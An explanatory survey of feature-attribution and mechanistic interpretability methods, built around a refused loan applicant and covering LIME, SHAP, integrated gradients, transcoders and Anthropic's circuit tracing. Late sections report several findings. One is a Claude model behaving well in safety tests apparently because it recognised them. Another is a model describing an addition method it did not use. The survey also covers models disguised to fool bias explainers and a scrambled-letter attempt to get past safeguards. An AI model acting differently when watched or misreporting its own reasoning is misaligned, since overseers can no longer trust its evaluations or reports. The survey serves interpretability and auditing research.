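The refused applicant may care more about the four facts on the application than about past borrowers. The most widely used explanation methods score each fact by how much it contributed to the 0.81. Researchers call this feature attribution, where a feature is an input variable. In a photograph, the features are usually pixels, so the scores form a picture called a saliency map, which highlights the important areas. Researchers also make these maps for agents that play video games.

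### A straight line near one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. A network may be too complicated to describe as a whole, but for people very similar to this applicant its behaviour may be close to a straight line. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the applicant, runs the network on each and fits a simple formula to the results. (With text it deletes words, and with photographs it greys out patches.) It looks for the formula $g$ that minimises

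$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $f$ is the network and $D$ is the distance between a copy $z$ and the real applicant $x$, so close copies count for more. The term $\Omega$ penalises long formulas. For the loan, the result might be

$$0.845 + 0.03\,\text{income} - 0.07\,\text{debt} - 0.04\,\text{missed} + 0.005\,\text{years},$$

which comes to 0.81 for this applicant, with income and debt in tens of thousands. According to the formula, cutting the debt by 3,000 would add only 0.02, and the applicant would have to get it down to about 2,000 to reach 0.90. But 2,000 is a long way from 15,000, and the line may not hold that far out.

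Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no straight line will be faithful if the network's behaviour curves sharply even close to the applicant, though the software can measure and report the fit. The choice of features also limits what LIME can find. For example, no set of image patches can explain why a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", because the whole picture is sepia.

### Dividing the credit between two faults

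When two inputs produce a result only in combination, someone has to choose a rule for dividing the credit. The most popular rule comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on it. The idea is to add the features one at a time, note how much each changes the output when it arrives, and average over every possible order. For feature $i$ out of a set $F$, this gives

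$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when the model has only the features in $S$.

Suppose one bank refuses people who have both high debt and a missed payment, and another refuses people who have either. The table shows each bank's decision for each combination, with 1 for a refusal.

| Rule | Neither fault | High debt only | Missed payment only | Both | Shapley value of each fault |
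|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

For an applicant with both faults, adding the first fault under the AND rule changes nothing, and adding the second causes the refusal. Each fault is added second in one of the two orders, so each gets (0 + 1)/2 = ½. Under the OR rule, the first fault causes the refusal and the second changes nothing, so each again gets ½.

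If the applicant now pays off the debt, the AND bank approves the loan, because both faults were necessary for its refusal. The OR bank still refuses the loan, because either fault was enough. Nobody could predict this difference from the scores, which are the same at both banks and leave out how the inputs combine.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of their type with three properties. The scores and a starting value add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of other features. Both rows of the table satisfy all three properties, so this applicant can't use the proof to choose between them.

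The calculation requires testing 16 combinations for the four facts on the loan application, but more than a billion for 30 facts. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore tests only a sample of combinations and fits a linear model to the results, as LIME does. It weights the combinations so that the model's coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

### Adding up the slopes

A network's slope, or gradient, shows how fast the output changes as an input changes. It is quick to calculate but can miss an obvious cause. Suppose a refusal score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as debt goes from nothing to 10,000, then stays at 1. For someone who owes 20,000, the slope is zero, so the debt would get no credit for a refusal it caused.

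Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed, solves this by adding up the slopes on a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, debt is measured in tens of thousands and the baseline is no debt. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives the debt a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The inputs' scores always add up to this change. The method needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations, even for a photograph with many thousands of pixels.

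Integrated gradients doesn't always agree with Shapley values. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". They argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to meet certain requirements, but others later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four corrected versions of the claim.

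### Compared with whom?

Both methods compare the applicant with a reference, and the choice of reference can reverse the sign of an input's score. If the bank's model were exactly the straight line above, the Shapley value of the debt would be −0.07 times the amount by which the applicant's debt exceeds the comparison group's average.

| Comparison group | Average debt | Score for the applicant's debt |
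|---|---|---|
| People with no debt | 0 | −0.105 |
| Approved applicants | 10,000 | −0.035 |
| All applicants | 20,000 | +0.035 |

All three scores are correct, but a bank legally required to give reasons could say that the debt counted for or against the applicant, depending on the group it picked. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that Lundberg and Lee's proof applies only after someone has decided how to treat missing features.

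Defenders of these methods reply that the baseline should fit the question. For example, an applicant who wants to know why others got a loan should be compared with those who were approved. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a neutral baseline, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. But the formula multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, even if it is part of a black cat.

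Correlated inputs cause further problems. One version of SHAP fills in missing facts from random past applicants, which can create combinations that almost never occur, such as a tiny income with an enormous debt. Another version draws only on people who resemble the applicant in the facts already added. But if long-term residents tend to owe less, this version gives some credit to years at an address even when the network ignores that input. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that exact Shapley values can fail a consistency test when one input is derived from another.

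Causal variants add a diagram of which inputs cause which, so that an analyst can decide, for example, whether to attribute some of a debt's effect on the model's output to the low income that led to the debt. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) develops one such variant. Causal variants seem the most principled way to score correlated inputs, but they require the correct diagram, and banks rarely know for certain what caused a customer's debt.

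### Maps that survive a scrambled network

Saliency maps often look convincing because they highlight the object a person would look at. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network at all. It replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change completely.

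The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. Both resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without training. Plain gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A bird was still visible in its map after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because the method multiplies the gradients by the image. But the pattern of positive and negative scores lost its correlation with the original almost immediately.

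In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the wrong answers. The integrated gradients map of a handwritten zero still showed the zero clearly enough that an analyst could have taken it for a real explanation.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the test images were too easy. If a digit is the only thing in the picture, even a random network may respond to it, and the maps for the trained and random networks will match even if the method is sound. They paired photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group, here the espresso. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one.

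So the method does depend on the network in some cases. But for an ordinary photograph of one object, the map looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that the test, even when done carefully, may be too weak to choose between methods. A method that passes could still highlight the wrong things.

### Different scores for the same decision

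Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

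Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four data sets. For a network that predicted reoffending from seven facts about a defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings, meaning that facts near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs had the same word at fewer than one in ten of the top 11 ranks. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the regions being scored. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole patches, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

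Some of this disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. Plain gradients measure the effect of a small change in an input, while integrated gradients measures how much the input contributed compared with the baseline. In the study, methods of the same kind generally agreed with each other on tabular data and disagreed with the other kind. But practitioners do not usually choose a method by what it measures. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked how they would decide between them, 86% of the answers were arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or admissions that they didn't know.

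*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that part of the conflict is unavoidable when inputs are strongly correlated. Of the two equally accurate loan models, one relies on debt and the other on missed payments. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when retraining replaces one with the other. A ranking that stays the same is either wrong about at least one model or incomplete because it declares a tie. Faithfulness matters most to the refused applicant, because only one of the models made the decision, while stability matters more to someone who wants to learn about borrowers in general.

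### Models built to hide their bias

A bank could also have a reason to want misleading scores. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely by race or gender, then disguised them. The table shows how often the disguise moved the top score to a harmless feature.

| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants' risk of reoffending | 100% | 84% |
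| Violent crime in US communities | 100% | 100% |
| German loan applicants | 91% | 85% |

The models disguised from LIME made the same decisions as the openly biased ones in every test case. Those disguised from SHAP did so in 75% to 91% of cases, so disguising a model from SHAP removed some of its bias.

LIME and SHAP are vulnerable because they depend on how a model treats artificial inputs, and it may treat real people differently. An auditor could avoid this problem by examining the model's actual decisions. If a lender refused every woman and approved every man, this would be obvious from its records, whatever the scores were. Subtler bias would be harder to find this way, particularly if a legitimate reason for refusal is more common in one group.

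### What the scores can't predict

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even when nobody is cheating. A simple case shows why. Suppose the applicant differs from the baseline only in debt, and consider two networks:

| Debt | Score from network A | Score from network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
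| 12,000 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 15,000 (applicant) | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The scores must add up to the change from the baseline, so the debt gets −0.14 in both networks. Yet paying off 3,000 would get the applicant a loan from network A and hurt their chances with network B.

The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would have got from its own function alone. If someone uses only these scores to decide which of two ways the model behaves near the applicant, such as whether its output rises or falls with debt, their guaranteed rate of correct answers for the first behaviour plus their guaranteed rate for the second can't exceed 1, a total they could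 also get by tossing a coin.

The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes values outside the range in question. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the applicant with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but linear models don't. For a linear model, subtracting the baseline average from the applicant's value and dividing the feature's score by the result gives the feature's coefficient, whose sign shows which way to change the feature.

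"Guaranteed" refers to the worst case over all such models, and training may rarely produce anything as odd as network B. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether the scores showed if the model was sensitive to a feature, and which way to change the feature to raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Changing the baseline sometimes helped integrated gradients, but there was no way to know beforehand which baseline would help. Plain gradients and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tables, but all the methods were close to chance on images.

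This is strong evidence against using Shapley values to advise an applicant on what to change, which is a common use. It doesn't show any error in how they divide the difference from the baseline, which is all they are meant to do. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then running the model on inputs that answer it. If the applicant wants to know whether a debt of 12,000 would be low enough, rerunning the model once with that debt gives the answer. Broader questions take more runs. In one of their examples, checking whether a model is sensitive to a group of ten features took about 20,000 runs, which would be easy for the loan network but would take a lot of computation for a large language model.

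### Scores for language models

If the bank sends a 500-token application letter to a language model and gets a 100-token answer, there are 50,000 possible scores, one for each pair of input and output tokens. Analysts usually reduce this number by scoring the answer as a whole. A simple method is occlusion, which removes or replaces a word and measures how much less probable the same answer becomes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares occlusion with other methods on six models.

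Removing a word to test its importance produces text unlike most of a language model's training data, so the output may change because of the gap rather than the missing word. Gradients avoid this problem, but they measure the effect of tiny changes, whereas a person wants to know what would happen without the word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore concludes that neither approach meets its definition of faithfulness, which requires that scores predict the effects of interventions and that the interventions be of a kind the model was trained on.

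A language model can also fill in deleted text from memory. If someone deletes the sentence that gives Warsaw as the capital of Poland, the model can still write "Warsaw", and the sentence will seem irrelevant. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that this limited what removal could show for every method it tested. On hate speech, *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that integrated gradients often picked out a few toxic words and missed the context that made a post hateful. Masking those words still reduced the classifier's accuracy a lot, so a method can do well on the standard test while leaving out much of the reason.

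Some of the tests are also flawed because they use a method's scores to set how likely each word is to stay in the text. A method that gives every word a high score therefore keeps more of the text and seems more faithful. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by making every method keep the same amount. Until researchers settle on tests like this, a claim that one method is more faithful than another for language models isn't very informative.

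### Whether the scores help people

Input scores have given their best results when people used them to look for faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. In another test, people with no training in machine learning used the explanations to choose irrelevant words to remove from a text classifier's inputs, which made the classifier more accurate on new web pages.

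Helping someone with an individual decision is harder. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) call Shapley values the de facto standard for tables of data, and report one of the largest tests of whether they are useful. The 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, each with either one of eight versions of Shapley values or no explanation. None of the versions made their decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and had no obvious reason to want this result. An employee at the bank who sees SHAP scores while reviewing the network's refusals might therefore overturn no more of the wrong ones, and feel surer about letting them stand.

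Some studies do find that people make better decisions when given explanations, though the explanation isn't always the reason. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive text. Highlighting words with LIME helped them, but highlighting random words also helped, so at least some of the benefit can't have come from knowing which words mattered to the model. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts were 81.7% accurate with added saliency maps and 75% accurate without, but there were too few participants to rule out chance.

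The choice of task can also make a method look better than it is. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people saw only the highlighted parts of photographs and guessed what the classifier had recognised. They were right 89.7% of the time with the new method and 91.7% with GradCAM. But people do better on this task when the map shows the object, whether or not the network used it. A faithful map of the husky classifier would highlight snow, and people would do badly with it.

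Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by simulating both the data and the AI, so they knew exactly what each decision depended on. They showed 200 people graphs with highlighted sections and asked them to predict the AI's answers. The highlighting overlapped with the true section by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People did worse at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted the answers well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

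## Following the computation inside a model

Lowering the applicant's debt and rerunning the loan network shows whether the debt mattered, but not how it led to the 0.81. Researchers investigate how by changing values in the middle of the calculation. This work is part of a field called mechanistic interpretability, and most of the field's recent work is on language models.

### Copying a value from one run to another

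Activation patching compares two runs that have similar inputs but different outputs. (An activation is any value the network calculates along the way.) Suppose a second applicant is identical to the refused one except for a debt of 12,000, and the network gives this applicant 0.91. The unit that passed on 0.85 for the refused applicant now passes on

$$-0.4(3.0) + 1.1(1.2) + 0.6(1) - 0.1(4) + 0.2 = 0.52.$$

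The analyst runs the network on the refused applicant again, but overwrites the 0.85 with 0.52 and lets the later layers carry on from there. If the output rises from 0.81 to 0.88, the patch has closed this share of the gap between the two applicants:

$$\frac{0.88 - 0.81}{0.91 - 0.81} = 70\%.$$

The analyst can then repeat this for the other 199 inner units. The shares need not add up to 100%, because units can work together.

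The direction of the copying also matters, so it is worth patching in both directions. Suppose a network refuses an applicant if either of two units is high, and both are high for the refused applicant and low for the approved one. Lowering one unit to the approved applicant's value doesn't change the refusal, because the other unit still causes it, so neither unit seems to matter. But copying one high value into the approved applicant's run turns the approval into a refusal.

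For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer reads from the list and adds to it. Attention layers move information from one token's list to another's. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one token at a time, using neurons like those in the loan network. An analyst can map where the important information is at each stage by patching the list for one token after one layer, then trying other tokens and layers. But each list also holds a lot of other information, so the map doesn't show what the model represents at those locations.

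### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap in the same numbers, as the theory of superposition holds, an analyst has to separate them before naming them. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that tries to do this. It rebuilds an activation $x$ as a sum of feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by a strength $f_i$ of zero or more. Training minimises

$$L = \Big\|x - \sum_i f_i d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

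The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero so that a person has only a few features to read.

In the earlier example with three features, a letter that mentions only a bankruptcy gave the two neurons the values (1, 0). Strengths of 1, 0 and 0 for bankruptcy, French and farmer rebuild these values exactly, but so do strengths of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.1 for the first set of strengths and 0.25 for the second, so training favours the first, which is correct.

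The penalty also introduces an error. A bankruptcy strength of 0.95 gives a reconstruction error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.095. The total of 0.0975 is slightly lower than 0.1, so the autoencoder learns to understate the bankruptcy strength. A letter with all three features gives neuron values of (0, 0), from which no autoencoder could recover the features.

In practice nobody knows the directions beforehand, so the autoencoder learns them from the model's activations on a large amount of text. A person or another model then labels each feature by reading passages that activate it. These labels are guesses that need testing.

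### A substitute that people can read

A sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one point, but the next MLP layer still acts on that state with thousands of neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explored transcoders, which replace the layer. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. It has more units than the layer, but only a few are active at a time.

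In March 2025 Anthropic built its circuit tracing method on a variant of this idea. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

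where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the strengths of the features at layer $\ell'$ and each $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds their directions. Training again minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty.

Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for each token. They tested the approach on a smaller research model by replacing all its MLP layers with a transcoder. The most probable next token stayed the same for 50% of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones, where the model was more than 80% confident.

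A substitute that disagrees with the model half the time can't explain a particular decision. So for each prompt, the researchers add an error term at each layer and token, equal to the difference between the real output and the transcoder's. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at their values from the real run. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two reach the answer in the same way.

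With these parts fixed, the direct influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is a simple product of the first feature's strength and a weight:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}.$$

The attribution graph shows these influences as arrows leading from the words of the prompt to one output token. Suppose a "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.3 into a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 0.6. A "say a capital" feature contributes another 0.6 and an error term 0.1, so the total input to "say Austin" is 1.3. Dividing this total among its sources requires no special rule like the one used for Shapley values, because the inputs add up. But a feature only becomes active above a threshold. If the threshold here were 1, "say Austin" would need both contributions of 0.6 to become active, and the arrows would not show that.

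Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software removes the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, while reducing the behaviour explained by only 20%. Researchers then group related features by hand.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have first identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or it might have used a memorised link from Dallas to Austin.

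The graph contained both routes. In the longer one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features for naming a capital. Together these activated "say Austin". The shorter one did not pass through Texas.

The graph describes the substitute, so they tested it by changing the same features in the real model.

| Change inside the model | What the model wrote |
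|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress "Dallas" | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

The last test is a form of activation patching. They ran the model on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the California features. They then activated those features in the original run and suppressed the Texas features. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model answered with the capital of California. This is hard to explain if the model was only using a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, so it probably did use Texas as an intermediate step.

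However, these interventions are often unnaturally strong. To suppress a feature, the researchers usually set it to a negative multiple of its normal value rather than to zero. To make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym, they needed about four times the normal strength of the synonym features. Such a large change shows that the model can use a feature in a certain way, but it is weaker evidence of how much the feature mattered in the original run. Some effects on other features also follow automatically from the way the researchers make the change. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

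The computation that determines a word can happen well before the model writes it. In a rhyming couplet about someone who sees a carrot, the first line ended with "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, and suppressing them there changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for a chosen word at the line break, and the model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. But they found such planning features in only about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may have failed to capture them in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

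### Two accounts of the same sum

The model added 36 and 59 by combining two results, rather than by using the method taught in schools. One set of features estimated the sum at around 92. Another set used only the last digits and stored the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, the two results gave 95.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model output 98 with high confidence. The tens digit stayed correct, as expected if separate features handle the rough size of the answer. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 plus 9, but the researchers warn against reading much into this, because suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 plus 6 would suggest.

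Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers computed a graph for the answer in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, not the method the model had described. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add because training rewarded correct predictions. These two ways of learning could easily produce different methods.

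Addition is also a good test of the labels, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when a feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues found this way that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling features from ordinary text alone. For example, they had labelled a feature as detecting answers that end in 5, when it actually detects a 6 and a 9 being added. Loan decisions have no such complete list of cases, so mistakes in labelling features like "unreliable borrower" would be much harder to catch.

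### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these reveal only a small part of what the model did. Each graph also explains only one token. Explaining a 100-token refusal would take 100 graphs, or a way to choose the token at which the refusal became settled.

The error terms are one reason for the failures. They have arrows leading out but none leading in, so an analyst who traces a cause back to one can't trace it any further. In one test, a request for password-stealing software had its letters scrambled to get past the model's safeguards. The model refused, but almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. An unusual loan application could cause the same problem, because a transcoder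 works worst on text unlike its training data.

Another gap is that the method copies attention patterns from the real run without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose (B), 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marked B as the correct option, but it did not show how the model identified B as correct, because that step was in the attention patterns. A follow-up in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread added arrows for the features that direct attention. It confirmed some hypotheses that the earlier work could not test, but many questions about attention remain open.

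A graph shows only active features, but a decision can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for declining to answer, which familiar names suppress. If the model invents a fact about somebody, something may have wrongly suppressed these features. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. A graph for a Jordan prompt alone would not have shown them.

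The most serious doubt is whether the substitute works like the model. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph may therefore show individual steps correctly but be wrong about the end result of a long chain of them.

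Cross-layer transcoders also tend to shorten the chain. On a puzzle about capitals, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version reduced this to fewer steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder replaced a calculation with several steps with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same answer, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The study was a one-week project, and its evidence from real language models is preliminary. But this fault could create a path like the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, whereas the swap supports the step through Texas.

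### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers can avoid a substitute by drawing the graph with the model's own neurons. In *Language Model Circuits are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2025), researchers at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. They also repeated the task of going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons handled particular steps, such as finding the state, and changing these neurons changed the answer.

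Using neurons directly requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error. Transluce's result seems to contradict Ameisen and colleagues, who found that transcoders did far better than neurons on every measure they used. Ameisen and colleagues tested neurons by setting all the weaker ones to zero, while Transluce chose neurons by their estimated effect on the output. This may account for much of the difference.

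Researchers can also compare a model's neurons before and after further training, because each neuron in the new version has a counterpart in the old one. Shone and Dunlap used this comparison to examine models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so an auditor who only asked the models questions might have concluded that they had forgotten it.

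Other groups can now check such work on models with public weights. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program, builds attribution graphs and lets users test them by changing features. Researchers at five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote a joint account of replications and extensions. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath contributed to it.

### DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would make any activation readable. The team measured progress mainly by how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team calls relying on this measure a mistake, because nobody knew what a smaller but still substantial reconstruction error meant for understanding the model.

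The team learned more from practical tests. It had predicted that a classifier using a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, but this was mostly wrong. Using the features to make models forget things also worked poorly. In 2025 the team published these results in a post and announced in its title that it was "deprioritising" the research. It still considers sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

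These results undermine the claim that the autoencoders had found the units the model uses, since one would expect those units to be better for such tasks. The features may still be meaningful, because a classifier can do well by using information spread over thousands of features, most of which a readable classifier leaves out.

The team's preferred example is work by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In safety tests before release, the model misbehaved 0% of the time, apparently because it often recognised that it was in a test. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with recognising tests. When they subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points out that this simple method worked better than more complex ones. The result shows that recognising tests affected the model's behaviour, but it doesn't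 explain how.

The podcaster Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI models are thinking. Others think the field is giving up too early. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers judge every method by its score on a practical task, they will keep the methods that score well rather than those that explain something. This warning is fair for tasks where an opaque classifier would do just as well, but it seems less fair for the Sonnet tests, which were used to answer a question about causes.

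### Words the model is ready to say

Anthropic's researchers have also used methods that read a model's state directly, without building a graph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes training one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description, with a reward for accurate rebuilding. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test but did not mention this, and other methods supported this finding.

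The descriptions are easy to read but hard to check. The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so a description could contain invented details. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* also objects that an analyst can't tell which part of the activation led to which part of the description.

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which produces a list of words rather than a description. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start by asking how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ would change the final layer, at the same token and all later ones. They average the answer over token positions and 1,000 texts:

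$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers for token $t$ at layer $\ell$. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ gives an estimate of its effect on the final layer, and the model's usual last step turns that estimate into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation would tend to make the model say at some point, if the subject came up. Averaging removes effects specific to one text, where the activation might lead to a quite different word.

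When told to count to five and "introspect deeply", Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote only the numbers. As it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". None of these words appeared in the prompt or the answer.

The J-space is the set of activations built from a few of these word directions. Researchers can patch it by measuring how strongly an activation points towards each of two words, then swapping the two amounts and leaving everything else unchanged. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it did not write down. The words in the lens therefore seem to take part in the reasoning rather than merely accompany it.

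Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace. In global workspace theory, the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities to the human workspace but discuss limits to the parallel and propose further tests.

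The lens can show an investigator a consideration that the model never mentions. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Suppose "foreign" appeared while a bank's language model was reading a loan application, and the refusal mentioned only debt. An auditor would have good reason to suppress the direction for "foreign" and run the decision again, because the list of words alone would not show that being foreign affected the answer.

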